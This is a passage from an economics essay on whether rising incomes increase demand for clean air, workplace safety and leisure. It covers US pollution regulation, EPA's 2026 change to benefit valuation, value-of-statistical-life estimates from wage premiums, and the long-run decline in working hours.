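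The carbon result makes it unlikely that factories became cleaner just by burning less fuel, since that would have reduced carbon dioxide too. It does not rule out cheaper filters. A scrubber removes sulphur dioxide but not carbon dioxide, so a fall in scrubber prices would look like a higher tax on sulphur alone. So would the economies of scale in cleaning that Andreoni and Levinson describe, which this model leaves out. But a factory has no reason to fit even a cheap scrubber without a rule, so cheaper equipment probably helped mostly by making strict rules easier to accept.

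### One cause at a time

Shapiro and Walker then used the model to simulate 1990 to 2008, with one cause changing as it actually did and the others held at their 1990 levels.

If foreign competition alone had changed, nitrogen oxide emissions in 2008 would have been about 5 percent below their 1990 level. The effect is small because China mostly exported low-skill goods, which are not especially dirty to make, and imports met less than a tenth of American demand. If American productivity and export costs alone had changed, emissions would have risen by about 10 percent around 2000, then fallen almost back to their 1990 level. A plant that needs less labour per ton of steel frees workers for other production, which also pollutes. Changes in regulation alone would have produced most of the actual fall.

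The model is crude and leaves out power stations and cars. Its estimate of how much regulation contributed depends on assumptions that nobody can check directly. But the trading scheme and the carbon comparison both support its conclusion, and the other causes would have to be several times stronger than estimated to change the ranking.

### What richer households bought

Regulation is a political route to cleaner production. Shapiro and Walker's results give little sign that consumers also cleaned up production through the market, by choosing less polluting goods as they grew richer. After 2000, changes in how Americans divided their spending between industries would by themselves have raised nitrogen oxide emissions by roughly 20 percent.

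Levinson and O'Brien (2019), in *Environmental Engel Curves*, tested the idea with household data. An Engel curve shows how spending on something changes with income when prices stay the same. Their curves relate a household's income to the pollution that factories, farms and power stations emit to make what it buys. They took American spending surveys from 1984 to 2012, with about 850 categories of income and spending, and multiplied each purchase by the emission rate for making it and all its inputs. They used 2002 emission rates for every year, so any change in their results comes from what people bought rather than from cleaner factories.

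Richer households caused more pollution, but less than in proportion to their income. A household with income one percent above the median caused about 0.3 percent more PM10, after adjusting for characteristics such as age, family size and education. Pollution at a given real income also fell over time. A household earning about $31,000 after tax, in 2002 dollars, caused 11.1 pounds of PM10 in 1984, and one with the same real income caused 9.9 pounds in 2012.

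Average income in the surveys grew by 19 percent over the period. If households had simply bought more of everything, their PM10 would have risen by 2.26 pounds. Because richer households buy a cleaner mix, income growth added only 0.88 pounds. The downward shift of the curve removed about 1.4 pounds, so PM10 fell slightly overall. Levinson and O’Brien attribute about half of the improvement to income, which is right compared with pollution growing as fast as income, but income growth on its own still increased pollution.

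The cleaner mix of purchases may also have nothing to do with wanting clean air. Few people know how much soot a sofa factory emits, and Levinson and O'Brien call the preference for cleaner goods "possibly coincidental". Regulation may have caused part of the downward shift by making polluting goods more expensive. Changes in what households buy have also had a small effect compared with changes in production methods. Between 1984 and 2012, the sulphur dioxide emitted to make an average household's purchases would have risen from 117 to 118 pounds if production technology had not changed, while the amount in American air fell by 73 percent.

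The curves leave out exhaust from people's own cars and treat imports as if American factories had made them. Within those limits, this is good evidence that purchases did not clean up American industry. If demand for clean air made factories cleaner, it must have done so mainly through politics.

### Where the rules came from

The Clean Air Act got its modern form in 1970. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day that April. Senator Edmund Muskie, who led work on the bill, was a likely opponent for President Nixon at the next election, and both men wanted to look tough on pollution. The Senate passed its bill unanimously, and only one member voted against the House version. The act required the new Environmental Protection Agency to set air standards that protect health with "an adequate margin of safety".

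Politicians were clearly competing to meet voters' demand for less pollution, but whether rising income caused that demand is less clear. An income effect should build up slowly. American incomes had been rising for decades, but public concern about pollution surged in about five years, and 1970 was a recession year. Growing wealth may have made the public receptive, but news coverage and new campaign groups fit the timing better.

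Ballots give more direct evidence on the effect of income. Californians can force a binding vote on a proposed law by collecting enough signatures. Kahn and Matsusaka (1995), in *Demand for Environmental Goods*, studied all 16 environmental measures that reached the ballot this way between 1970 and 1994. Across 57 counties, they compared the share of yes votes with average income, controlling for education, city population and county income from farming, forestry, construction and manufacturing.

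Around the average income, support rose with income for 13 of the 14 environmental measures, and the relationship was statistically significant for ten. At the top of the income range, support fell as income rose for 12 of the measures, significantly for six. Most of those six would have paid for parks and other public land, and another would have kept toxic chemicals out of drinking water. Kahn and Matsusaka suggest that rich people turn to private substitutes, such as country homes and bottled water.

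Counties that depended on farming, forestry, construction or manufacturing tended to vote no, because their residents stood to lose income. The pattern held even for a 1990 timber industry measure that looked like a limit on clear-cutting but would have made it easier. Counties with the characteristics associated with support for the genuine forest measure tended to oppose this one.

Support for environmental laws rises with income, at least up to a point, but it is less clear how much of this is due to income itself. In the California data, the correlation between a county's income and its share of college graduates rose from 0.7 in 1972 to 0.9 in 1994, so the effects of income and education are hard to separate. Education may raise support because educated voters can more easily learn what a measure does, and confused voters tend to vote no. *Environmental Voting in the American States*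 (2001) compares a successful toxics measure in California with a failed recycling measure in Massachusetts, and suggests that the content of the campaign message may matter more than the amount of paid publicity.

Party affiliation also helps explain support, adding about 13 percentage points, on average, to the share of variation between California counties that could be explained. Kahn and Matsusaka treat this as a modest addition to what income and local industry explain. But *Voting Green*, which covers 29 measures in 13 states, found party strength to be the most consistent predictor of support, though income and education were also consistently significant. Evidence from California alone may therefore overstate the importance of economic interests.

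Few of the California measures dealt with factory smoke, and only six of the 16 became law. They show who favours environmental protection at a given moment, but not whether growing incomes caused air rules to tighten after 1990. A rough calculation suggests that incomes could explain only part of the change. Between 1990 and 2008, American income per head rose by about a third and the population by about a fifth. With the survey elasticity of 0.59, each person would pay about 18 percent more for the same improvement in air quality, and the whole population about 44 percent more, whereas Shapiro and Walker's implied tax at least doubled.

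Other factors must explain the rest. Medical evidence that fine particles kill people became much stronger during the 1990s and 2000s, and cheaper pollution controls made strict rules less costly to meet. The 1990 rules may also have been much weaker than what people were already willing to pay for, so regulators were partly catching up with existing demand. All three explanations could be true, and the evidence here can't show how much each contributed.

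### EPA stops pricing the benefits

Rising income does directly enter one calculation in American air regulation. For decades, EPA estimated how many early deaths a major rule would prevent and multiplied that number by the value of a statistical life, which it raises as incomes grow. In January 2026 the agency stopped doing this for fine particles and ozone.

EPA announced in its *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026), which accompanied a rule on new gas turbines, that it will stop putting a money value on a rule's health benefits until it is "confident enough in the modeling". It will still estimate how many tons of pollution a rule prevents. The agency argued that the old figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", especially now that the air is cleaner and the remaining effects are harder to measure. ABC News (2026) quoted EPA's administrator,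 Lee Zeldin, as saying the agency would still consider lives saved when it sets limits.

The benefits are uncertain, but that is a weak reason to leave them out. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, a critique from the environmental economics institute Resources for the Future, points out that EPA had published ranges and confidence intervals alongside its estimates for decades. Expert reviews found no safe threshold for fine particles, and some studies find that each extra microgram does more harm when the air is fairly clean. Compliance costs are uncertain too, yet EPA still counts them in dollars. In its turbine analysis, EPA discusses the uncertainty in costs in six lines and says that its cost estimates may be too high.

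When people compare totals, leaving out an uncertain benefit has the same effect as setting it at zero. Suppose a weaker rule would save power companies $30 million a year and cause five extra deaths. At $10 million per expected death, roughly the figure American agencies use, the old method would show a net loss of $20 million. The new method would show a saving of $30 million and report the extra soot only in tons. This example supports the critics who told Michigan Public (2026) that the change could make it easier to roll back regulations.

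The turbine rule is a less clear case. *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*, by the law firm Taft, treats it as a stricter standard. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, calls it weak and objects to looser limits for some temporary turbines, including ones that can power data centres. Both say EPA left the value of better health out of its economic analysis.

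The change does not repeal any legal duty. EPA must set national outdoor air standards to protect health, whatever they cost, so it could never legally base them on the dollar figures. The figures were more useful for persuading people. When EPA tightened the standard for fine particles in 2024, it told the public that the new limit would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths in 2032 and bring as much as $77 of health benefits for each dollar spent. In November 2025, under a new administration, the agency asked a federal appeals court to strike that standard down.

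Voters can't see most fine particles or tell which deaths they caused, so they depend on estimates like these to know what a rule is worth to them. Without an official figure, they may not notice when a rule change makes the air dirtier, even if they want clean air as much as before. Universities and campaign groups can fill part of the gap by using EPA's public software to estimate the deaths and the dollar value of the health benefits, as long as the agency keeps publishing emissions. But EPA would not have to put those figures next to the costs when it justifies a rule.

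## Safer work in the United States

EPA based its dollar figure for a death avoided partly on wages. Economists compare what people earn in dangerous jobs with what similar people earn in safer ones, and treat the difference as the price of the danger. Safety at work should be the unpriced good that rising income is most likely to protect through the market, because a steelworker can ask for more money or take another job, while a family living beside the mill has no way to charge it for its smoke.

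### How a wage can carry a price for danger

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that pay varies with how hard, dirty or dishonourable the work is. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy, 2003) quotes him in its review of more than 60 studies of whether deadlier jobs pay more. Economists call this extra pay a compensating wage difference.

Suppose two logging companies each employ 10,000 people. The yearly risk of a fatal accident is 1 in 10,000 at the first and 2 in 10,000 at the second. Loggers will join the second company only if it pays $1,000 a year more. That company then spends an extra $10 million a year on wages and can expect one extra death. Its workers would together give up $10 million to avoid one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. No worker has agreed to die for that sum, since each has accepted only a small added risk for $1,000.

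The second company now has a reason to cut the risk. If equipment that lowers the risk to 1 in 10,000 costs $6 million a year, the company saves $4 million a year by buying it. If the equipment costs $12 million, the company does better to keep the danger and pay the loggers for it. But if the loggers grow richer and ask $1,500 for the same risk, the danger costs the company $15 million a year. It then has a reason to buy even the $12 million equipment, without any law or campaign.

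A simple version of the model in Viscusi and Aldy shows why richer workers should ask for more. Let p be the risk of death, w the wage, and U(w) the satisfaction of living on that wage, with death counted as zero. The worker's expected satisfaction is (1 − p)·U(w). To keep it constant as the risk grows, the wage has to rise at the rate

dw/dp = U(w) / ((1 − p)·U′(w))

where U′(w) is the extra satisfaction from one more dollar. A higher wage increases the top of the fraction, since the worker has a better life to lose. It also reduces the bottom, since one more dollar matters less to someone who already has many. Both changes raise the price of danger.

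Raw pay figures rarely show this price. People who can earn a lot tend to choose jobs that are both safe and well paid, so lawyers earn more than loggers. To find the price, economists have to compare workers who are alike in education, age and other things that affect pay.

### The price of danger from 1940 to 1980

Costa and Kahn (2003), in *Changes in the Value of Life, 1940-1980*, did this for five dates. They took men's wages from the censuses of 1940 to 1980 and matched each man to the fatal accident rate in his industry, using figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Their main sample was full-time workers aged 18 to 45, without farming, transport, telecommunications and utilities. For each census they fitted an equation of this kind:

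hourly wage = β × (deaths per million hours worked in the industry) + other factors

The other factors were age, race, foreign birth, marriage, education, blue-collar work, living in a metropolitan area, and state. Because the equation measures risk in deaths per million hours, the value of a statistical life is a million times β. In 1990 dollars, this value for men aged 18 to 30 who had attended or finished high school but gone no further was $1.0 million in 1940, $2.1 million in 1960 and $5.3 million in 1980. When the equation uses the logarithm of the wage, the value rises from $1.0 million to $4.3 million.

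In 1940, miners faced about 0.72 more deaths per million hours than similar men in trade. At that year's price for risk, the extra danger was worth about 72 cents an hour in wages. By 1980 the extra risk had fallen by two-thirds, to 0.24, but it was worth about $1.27 an hour.

Costa and Kahn then compared the five values with national income per person. They estimated an income elasticity of 1.7 (95 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 2.1) from the first version of the equation and 1.5 (0.9 to 2.1) from the second. By these estimates, people's willingness to pay for safety grew faster than their income.

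They regard the rising premium as strong evidence that demand for safety grew, because jobs were becoming safer at the same time. When the price and quantity of something both rise, the usual explanation is that people want more of it. If workers' wishes had stayed the same and better machinery had made safety cheaper, the premium for each unit of risk would have fallen. Employers would have removed the worst dangers first, and workers would have paid less to remove the ones that were left. A law that forced employers to make work safer would also have pushed the premium down.

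That is a good argument, but its numbers are fragile. The elasticity comes from a line fitted to five points, and almost anything that grew steadily between 1940 and 1980 would fit about as well as income does. The 1960 premium is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Part of the premium also pays for the risk of injury rather than death, since deadly jobs cause more injuries too. When Costa and Kahn allowed for non-fatal injuries in the 1980 data, the premium for men aged 18 to 30 dropped by about a quarter.

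Measuring risk by industry causes another problem. If coal and steel paid well because their unions were strong, the estimates would include some of that pay as compensation for danger. Costa and Kahn controlled for union membership by state, but this does not rule out the error. When they also controlled for the age, education, sex and race of each industry's workforce, the premiums became smaller and less certain but still rose over time.

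### What made the jobs safer

Between 1940 and 1980 the fatal accident rate fell by about 0.08 deaths per million hours worked, or roughly 16 deaths a year for every 100,000 full-time workers. About 90 percent of the fall came before 1960, and Congress did not pass the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which created OSHA, until 1970. The act may well have helped later, since deaths kept falling after it passed, but it can't explain the drop in the 1940s and 1950s.

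Between 82 and 100 percent of the fall happened within industries, mostly in construction and manufacturing, rather than because workers moved to safer industries. This resembles the technique effect in factory emissions, where firms made the same products with less pollution. But Costa and Kahn's calculation divides the economy into only five broad sectors, so a worker's move from a foundry to an electronics plant would count as manufacturing becoming safer.

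The timing does not fit the wage explanation very well. By 1960 the price of danger had roughly doubled, and nearly all of the fall in the death rate had already happened. Over the next 20 years the price rose to two and a half times its 1960 level, but the death rate fell only a little. Employers may have made the cheap improvements first, leaving only expensive ones for later. But the pattern would look the same if something other than wages had made work safer in the 1940s and 1950s.

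Costa and Kahn list employers' response to danger pay as one of several causes of safer work, and they don't estimate how much each contributed. Firms also replaced old equipment. Unions were large in the 1940s and 1950s and pressed for safety. States raised the compensation due to injured workers, which gave employers another reason to prevent accidents. Workers took more care as firms moved away from piece rates, which pay by the item. Most safety regulation came from the states until 1960, when the Labor Department began to impose federal standards.

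The evidence on early safety laws is mixed. Costa and Kahn cite one study in which federal coal mining rules from 1941 and 1969 reduced deaths, and another in which state mining laws from the early 1900s had no effect on fatal accidents.

Some of these causes could be the income effect working through unions and legislatures. But growth alone did not make work safer. Costa and Kahn report that death rates in coal mining were constant from 1904 to 1930, while Americans became a good deal richer.

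The improvement also reached the workers who had been most exposed. In 1940, non-white men worked in industries with 0.041 more deaths per million hours than the industries employing white men with similar characteristics in the same broad sector. By 1980 that gap had disappeared, and the gap between high school graduates and men with less schooling had shrunk from 0.014 to 0.003. Shared protections may help explain this, since a union contract or a safer machine protects everyone on the site. If each worker had mainly bought safety out of their own wages, one might expect the better paid to have gained more.

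### Why other estimates are lower

Most studies find that the value of a statistical life grows more slowly than income, or at about the same rate. Viscusi and Aldy estimate an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.6. In *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life*, Viscusi and Masterman (2017) use 953 estimates from 68 labour market studies and find an elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and about 1.1 in other countries.

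Differences in workers' incomes may explain part of the disagreement. Viscusi and Masterman found an elasticity of 2.58 near the bottom of the range of values and 0.35 near the top, which suggests that safety takes a growing share of income in poor countries and a shrinking share in rich ones. Costa and Kahn's value for 1940 is close to other researchers' value for Taiwan in 1987, so a high elasticity for American workers of that time is plausible. The evidence on poor countries is thin, though, because only two of the 13 foreign countries in Viscusi and Masterman's data, India and Pakistan, were not high-income.

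Selective publication also distorts the estimates. Researchers may leave out a result in which dangerous jobs seem to pay less, because it looks like a mistake. When Viscusi and Masterman corrected for this, their estimate of the US income elasticity fell from 0.72 to 0.52.

The best explanation of the gap comes from a study of Taiwan between 1982 and 1997, *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022). Over those years, the value of a statistical life grew about fivefold, while the average household's labour earnings grew by 60 percent and GDP per head grew about two and a half times. A comparison of the yearly averages, like the one Costa and Kahn made, gives an elasticity between two and five.

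But the premium in any year depends on what workers want, which jobs employers offer and who takes them, and the workers who mind danger least tend to take the riskiest jobs. If the mix of jobs changes as the economy grows, a simple comparison attributes the whole change in the premium to income. Hammitt and colleagues therefore first predicted how risky a job each worker would choose, given characteristics such as age, education and household income, and calculated the price of danger at that job. They then measured how this price varied with household income across all the workers and years, holding the risk constant. The elasticity dropped to between 0.65 and 0.91. Hammitt and colleagues think Costa and Kahn's estimate may have the same problem.

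This method also has a weakness, because its wage equation makes the price of danger proportional to the wage among workers in the same year, and that alone may keep the elasticity near or below one. The lower figures are still probably a better guide to the income effect, because they come closer to comparing people who differ only in income, while Costa and Kahn's estimate includes everything that changed in America over 40 years.

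Costa and Kahn's figures imply that income per person grew about 2.7-fold between 1940 and 1980. That growth would have raised the value of a statistical life from $1.0 million to about $1.8 million with an elasticity of 0.6, or to about $2.7 million with an elasticity of one. They estimated that it actually rose to between $4.3 million and $5.3 million. If the lower elasticities are right, income explains a substantial part of the rise, but far from all of it.

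Longer lives may explain some of the rest. Between 1940 and 1980, a 65-year-old's chance of dying within a year fell from about 3 percent to 2 percent. A young worker who expects a long and comfortable retirement has more to lose by dying at 25, and should want more pay to take that risk. Hammitt and colleagues suggest that in Taiwan, fast-growing industries such as electronics offered better careers, so older and more dangerous industries may have had to raise pay to keep their workers. Those raises would also appear as danger pay in a wage equation.

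### Why richer people might spend a rising share on survival

Hall and Jones, in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (2007), give a theoretical reason to expect an elasticity above one. A rich person can buy a third car or another television, but each adds less enjoyment than the one before. An extra year of life gives them another year to enjoy everything they already have. So as people get richer, they should spend a growing share of their income on staying alive.

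In their basic model, a year with consumption c gives satisfaction

u(c) = b + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

where b is a constant that makes life worth living, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Dividing by the satisfaction from one more dollar gives the value of a year of life in money:

value of a year = b·c^γ − c/(γ−1)

With γ = 2, the value Hall and Jones prefer, and b = 5 as an example, someone who consumes one unit a year values a year of life at 5 − 1 = 4 units, or four times their yearly consumption. If their consumption doubles, the value rises to 20 − 2 = 18 units, or nine times their new consumption.

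The share of American spending that went to health care grew from 5.2 percent in 1950 to 15.4 percent in 2000. In most of Hall and Jones's simulations, the share that would make people best off exceeds 30 percent by 2050. The result depends heavily on γ, and the best share falls over time when γ is close to one.

Expensive new treatments and generous insurance could also have raised health spending. Hall and Jones reply that health spending has risen as a share of GDP in almost every advanced country, though these countries pay for health care in very different ways. Jones's later summary, *Life and Growth*, puts the American share at more than 17 percent. But within the United States, an individual's health spending rises much less than proportionally with income. Hall and Jones think insurance may hide the effect of income, since insured patients don't pay the full price of their care.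 That may be true, but they still have little direct evidence from individuals.

Their evidence from wages has also become weaker. In 2007 they cited two studies in which the value of life grew roughly twice as fast as income, one by Costa and Kahn and the other an early draft by Hammitt, Liu and Liu titled "Survival is a Luxury Good". By 2022 the draft's title had become a question, and its preferred elasticity was below one, meaning that the value of life grew more slowly than income.

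The OECD recommends a default elasticity of one. Its *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives a value of a statistical life, in 2022 dollars, of $8.5 million for the United States, $8.4 million for the European Union, $7.1 million for all OECD members and $2.7 million for the world. It advises analysts to test their results with an elasticity of 0.5 in rich countries and 1.5 in poorer ones. Lowering the elasticity from one to 0.5 cuts Luxembourg's value from $19.2 million to $12.1 million, and raising it from one to 1.5 cuts Tanzania's from about $240,000 to $127,000. The OECD acknowledges that economists know less about how the value changes over time than about how it differs between countries.

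### When the worker can't refuse

All the wage-based figures depend on the assumption that employers pay extra for dangerous work, which some economists doubt. Dorman and Hagstrom (1998), in *Wage Compensation for Dangerous Work Revisited*, used American data from 1982 and found that the measured premium changed greatly when they controlled for industry characteristics. Their strongest result was that non-union workers probably faced both high risks and low wages.

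Payson, Dwyer and Payson argue in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)* (2026) that when employers respond to higher danger pay by cutting jobs, the wage gap settles below what workers would need to make up for the risk, so the standard estimates are too low. They also object that the method assumes workers already know the dangers of their jobs, even though governments hire engineers and epidemiologists to discover those dangers.

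The objection that workers may not know their risks applies more to occupational disease than to accidents, so danger pay is better evidence about accidents. Hammitt and colleagues found that their results hardly changed when they assumed workers had to guess next year's accident risk from the previous two years. Workers hear about falls and explosions but may not hear about a dust that causes cancer 20 years later. Viscusi and Aldy note that very few wage studies have tried to account for occupational disease.

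Payson and colleagues also point out that if wages exactly made up for danger, workers would not care about safety rules, because any cut in risk would bring an equal cut in pay. Unions have pressed for safer work for decades, which suggests that many workers did not feel fully paid for the danger.

Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025), in *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, tested whether employers with few competitors can avoid paying more for dangerous work. In American labour markets where a few employers dominate, wages were lower, but extra risk raised pay by a larger percentage, so the value of a statistical life was no lower. This is evidence against the view that employers' market power alone eliminates extra pay for danger. It is weaker evidence about people who can't afford to be without a job for a month.

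The market route works only when the employer has to win the worker's consent, and many workers are not in that position. Ann Rosenthal, a former safety lawyer at the US Labor Department, says in the Economic Policy Institute's *Unequal workplace power deprives workers of the ability to protect themselves* that many Americans still have no meaningful right to refuse a dangerous task. Those who quit to protect themselves lose their pay and often their unemployment insurance. Migrants whose right to stay in the country depends on their employer are even less able to refuse. If workers like these become more willing to pay for safety, the employer's costs don't change, because the workers will do the job anyway.

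## Shorter working hours since 1870

Workers who can bargain over danger can usually bargain over their hours too. For them, the wage is the price of free time, because an hour off costs an hour's pay. A pay rise therefore makes free time more expensive and also makes them richer.

### Two effects of a higher wage

When the wage of someone working 50 hours a week rises from $20 to $40 an hour, each hour off costs them $40 in lost pay instead of $20, which is a reason to work more. Economists call this the substitution effect. But this person could also cut their week to 40 hours and earn $1,600, up from $1,000. At that higher income, another free hour may be worth more to them than another $40. This is the income effect, and hours fall only if it is stronger than the substitution effect.

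A common utility function shows what decides this. Let c be consumption, h hours of work and w the hourly wage:

U = c^(1−σ)/(1−σ) − ψ·h^(1+1/θ)/(1+1/θ)

Here σ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as a person gets richer, ψ how unpleasant work is, and θ how flexible the person is about hours. People work until the pay from one more hour is worth just as much to them as the hour itself:

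w·c^(−σ) = ψ·h^(1/θ)

If all income comes from work, then c = w·h, and substitution gives

h = constant × w^((1−σ)/(σ+1/θ))

When σ equals one, the two effects cancel and hours don't change as wages rise. When σ is above one, doubling the wage would more than halve the value of an extra dollar if people kept working the same hours, so they work less.

### A halving in 150 years

Macroeconomists usually assume that the effects cancel, largely because American working hours have been flat since 1950. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) argue that postwar America is the exception. In data for 25 countries from 1870 to 1998, annual hours per person fell by about 0.46 percent a year. At that rate, hours halve in 150 years (e^(−0.00462 × 150) = 0.50). Some of the earliest figures are extrapolations, but the decline from 1950 to 1998 was nearly as fast,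 at 0.40 percent a year.

Boppart and Krusell then worked out which utility functions let hours fall at a steady rate while wages and consumption grow at steady rates. All of them depend on the expression

c·v(h·c^(ν/(1−ν)))

where v is a decreasing function and ν is a number below one. The function in the previous section, with σ above one, belongs to this family. If ν is positive, consumption multiplies hours inside v, so the same hour of work becomes a heavier burden as people get richer. When productivity grows by a factor γ, hours change by γ^(−ν) and consumption by γ^(1−ν).

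If productivity grows 2 percent a year and hours fall 0.4 percent a year, ν is about 0.2. Over 150 years, productivity would grow 19.5-fold, hours would fall by 45 percent, and consumption would grow 10.8-fold. If hours stayed constant, consumption would grow 19.5-fold, so people would give up almost half of their potential consumption for more free time.

Boppart and Krusell chose ν to fit the fall in hours, so their model shows only that stable preferences could have produced the trend.

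### Poor and rich countries today

*How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos, 2016) compared household surveys from 48 countries, counting unpaid work on family farms and in family businesses. Adults, including those without a job, averaged 28.5 hours of work a week in the poorest third of countries, 22.2 in the middle third and 18.9 in the richest. About three quarters of the gap between the poorest and richest countries came from differences in the share of adults who worked at all. Within most countries, people on lower wages also worked longer hours, but in the richest countries hours either did not vary with wages or rose with them.

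*Why are Average Hours Worked Lower in Richer Countries?* (Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and colleagues, 2019) used a model to separate the effect of income on working hours from that of taxes. The model used the utility function above with θ set to one. When the poorest countries were given the productivity of the richest but kept their own taxes and transfers, weekly hours fell from 28.2 to 21.7, closing 6.5 hours of a 9.1-hour gap, or 71 percent. When only taxes and transfers were changed, hours fell to 24.6, closing 40 percent of the gap. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent because the effects overlap. Income mattered more because productivity was about 16 times higher in the rich countries, while taxes took only about twice the share of GDP.

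In the model, hours fall as wages rise because the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect, though only slightly. With σ at 1.23, the elasticity of hours with respect to the wage is (1 − 1.23)/(1.23 + 1), or about −0.10, so a 10 percent higher wage cuts hours by about 1 percent.

The 71 percent figure is less reliable than it looks, because Bick and colleagues set σ so that the model would reproduce the whole gap. Anything else that makes hours differ between poor and rich countries, such as legal limits on the working week, therefore counts as an income effect. However, the model also predicts fairly well how hours vary with wages within countries, even though they did not use those figures to calibrate it.

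The size of the gap is also in dispute. NBER's *Variation in Working Hours Across Countries and Over Time* (2025) summarises a database by Amory Gethin and Emmanuel Saez that covers 160 countries. In this database, adults work 23 hours a week in low-income countries, 26 in upper-middle-income ones and 20 in high-income ones. The gap between poor and rich countries is therefore three hours, compared with nine in the earlier study. The earlier study had stricter standards for comparing surveys, but they left it with only 11 countries in its poorest third.

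Gethin and Saez (2026), in *How Much Does the World Work?*, reject the income explanation. They find that total paid hours of people aged 20 to 59 do not fall as countries develop, because women's paid hours rise as men's fall. Teenagers and older people work much less in rich countries, but national income no longer predicts their hours once Gethin and Saez account for schooling and pensions. They conclude that hours fell at those ages because governments invested in schools and pensions.

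That goes too far, because a country has to be fairly rich before it can keep its teenagers in school and pay its old people a pension. Holding schooling and pensions constant may therefore hide part of the income effect, just as holding literacy constant may have in the pollution data.

Their finding about prime-age adults is harder to answer, but part of the answer is that their figures leave out housework. A woman who replaces 20 hours of cooking and laundry with 20 hours in an office raises average paid hours but has as much free time as before. In the smaller set of countries with data on housework, Bick and colleagues found that people spent about 25 hours a week on housework, childcare and similar tasks in poor countries and 18 in rich ones. Free time has probably grown more with income than paid hours suggest.

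### Why American hours stopped falling

Between 1950 and 2013, average hours worked per working-age American showed no trend, although productivity kept growing. In nine other developed countries, hours fell by about 0.45 percent a year over roughly the same period, though Canada's were as flat as America's. If people want more free time as they get richer, American hours should have fallen too.

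*Cheap Thrills* (Kopytov, Roussanov and Taschereau-Dumouchel, 2020) shows that American men's paid hours kept falling after 1960 while women's rose. It also shows that total work, including housework and most childcare, fell between 1965 and 2017 by about 8 hours a week for women and almost 10 for men. This is the best reply to the American puzzle, though cheaper household machines, as well as higher income, may explain some of the drop.

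Boppart and Krusell offer several reasons why paid hours rose between about 1980 and 2000, the period that departs most from the long-run trend. The baby boomers reached their prime working years, and the Reagan administration cut taxes. Median wages also barely grew from the late 1970s. The first of the five conditions is that people must receive the income, so the theory predicts that if most workers' pay stagnates, their hours will too, however fast the economy grows.

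Boppart, Krusell and Olsson (2017), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, put these causes into one model and reproduced the trends for both men and women fairly well, but only by assuming that paid work was about 5.5 times as burdensome for women in the 1960s as in 2008. That number stands in for discrimination, social norms and everything else that kept women at home, so the model doesn't really explain why they took jobs. The model projects that American hours will fall again once this trend stops.

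### Unions, hours laws, taxes and cheaper entertainment

A worker who wants shorter hours usually can't leave a production line at three o'clock while everyone else stays until five. Andreescu, Loubes and colleagues (2025), in *Global Labour Hours in Paid and Unpaid Work*, therefore give politics a large role in reducing hours. They estimate that hourly productivity worldwide grew 24-fold between 1800 and 2025, while yearly hours per working-age person fell from 2,100 to 1,300. Their elasticity of −0.15, which they call "political", fits this well, since 24^(−0.15) is 0.62, the ratio of 1,300 to 2,100. But most of the reduction came between 1860 and 1980, when unions and labour parties were gaining strength, and countries with similar incomes cut hours at different speeds.

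Boppart and Krusell would attribute even political reductions in working hours to the income effect, because they treat institutions as responses to people's preferences over the long run. The timing of the reductions fits both the income and political explanations for most of the period, but politics better explains why hours fell faster in some countries than in others with the same income.

There is also evidence that workers still can't choose their hours freely. *Should Friday be the New Saturday?* (Jarosch, Pilossoph and Swaminathan, 2025) compares the hours Germans work with the hours they want, and estimates that a 37-hour cap on the working week would bring gains worth 0.6 to 1.2 percent of GDP. A cap would be of little use to employees if they could already choose their hours.

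Other economists attribute Europe's shorter hours to high taxes, which reduce what a worker keeps from an extra hour. People in high-tax countries do work less, but Gethin and Saez (2025), in *Global Working Hours*, found that the link disappears once they control for working-time rules and the share of workers in formal jobs. Hours are about 20 percent lower in countries with the strictest rules, such as France, than in countries with none, according to the NBER summary. This is only a correlation, and voters who want long holidays are more likely to pass laws that provide them.

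Free time has also become cheaper to enjoy, as the real price of recreation in the United States has more than halved since 1900. Across 42 countries, Kopytov and colleagues found that when recreation prices fell one percentage point a year faster, hours worked per person fell about a quarter of a point a year faster. They estimate that cheaper recreation mattered about a third as much as the income effect. In an earlier study they cite, Guillaume Vandenbroucke attributes 82 percent of the decline in American working hours from 1900 to 1950 to income and 7 percent to recreation prices.

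Since 1985, leisure has grown most among less educated Americans, whose wages grew slowest. The income effect can't explain this, but cheap entertainment helps explain it. Less educated people spend more of their recreation budget on audio and video goods, which became much cheaper, while better educated people spend more on things like club memberships and lessons, which did not.

### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

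In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times as high within a century. He thought three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week might then be enough. He reasoned that growth would soon satisfy absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. He accepted that needs that come from a wish to be above one's neighbours might never be satisfied.

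Keynes forecast economic growth well, and he was right that people would work less, but he greatly overestimated how much less. Americans are more than four times as rich as in 1940. But if the elasticity of working hours with respect to productivity is −0.15, even an eightfold rise in productivity would shorten a 48-hour week only to about 35 hours.

Keynes may have given too little weight to the needs he called relative. If people judge their house by the one next door, they will keep working for a better one even as both improve. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* points to distribution instead, since the well-off took most of the productivity gains after 1980. Keynes also expected the new leisure to come as a shorter working week, but much of it came as retirement. Bick and colleagues find that people aged 55 and over work an average of 21.8 hours a week in poor countries and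 7.6 in rich ones.

### Free time when labour loses its value

A nurse whose employer agrees can move to a four-day week by giving up a day's wages, even if her neighbours keep working five. Free time is therefore easier to get than clean air, which she can't have unless her neighbours have it too, but only for people who can afford to lose the pay.

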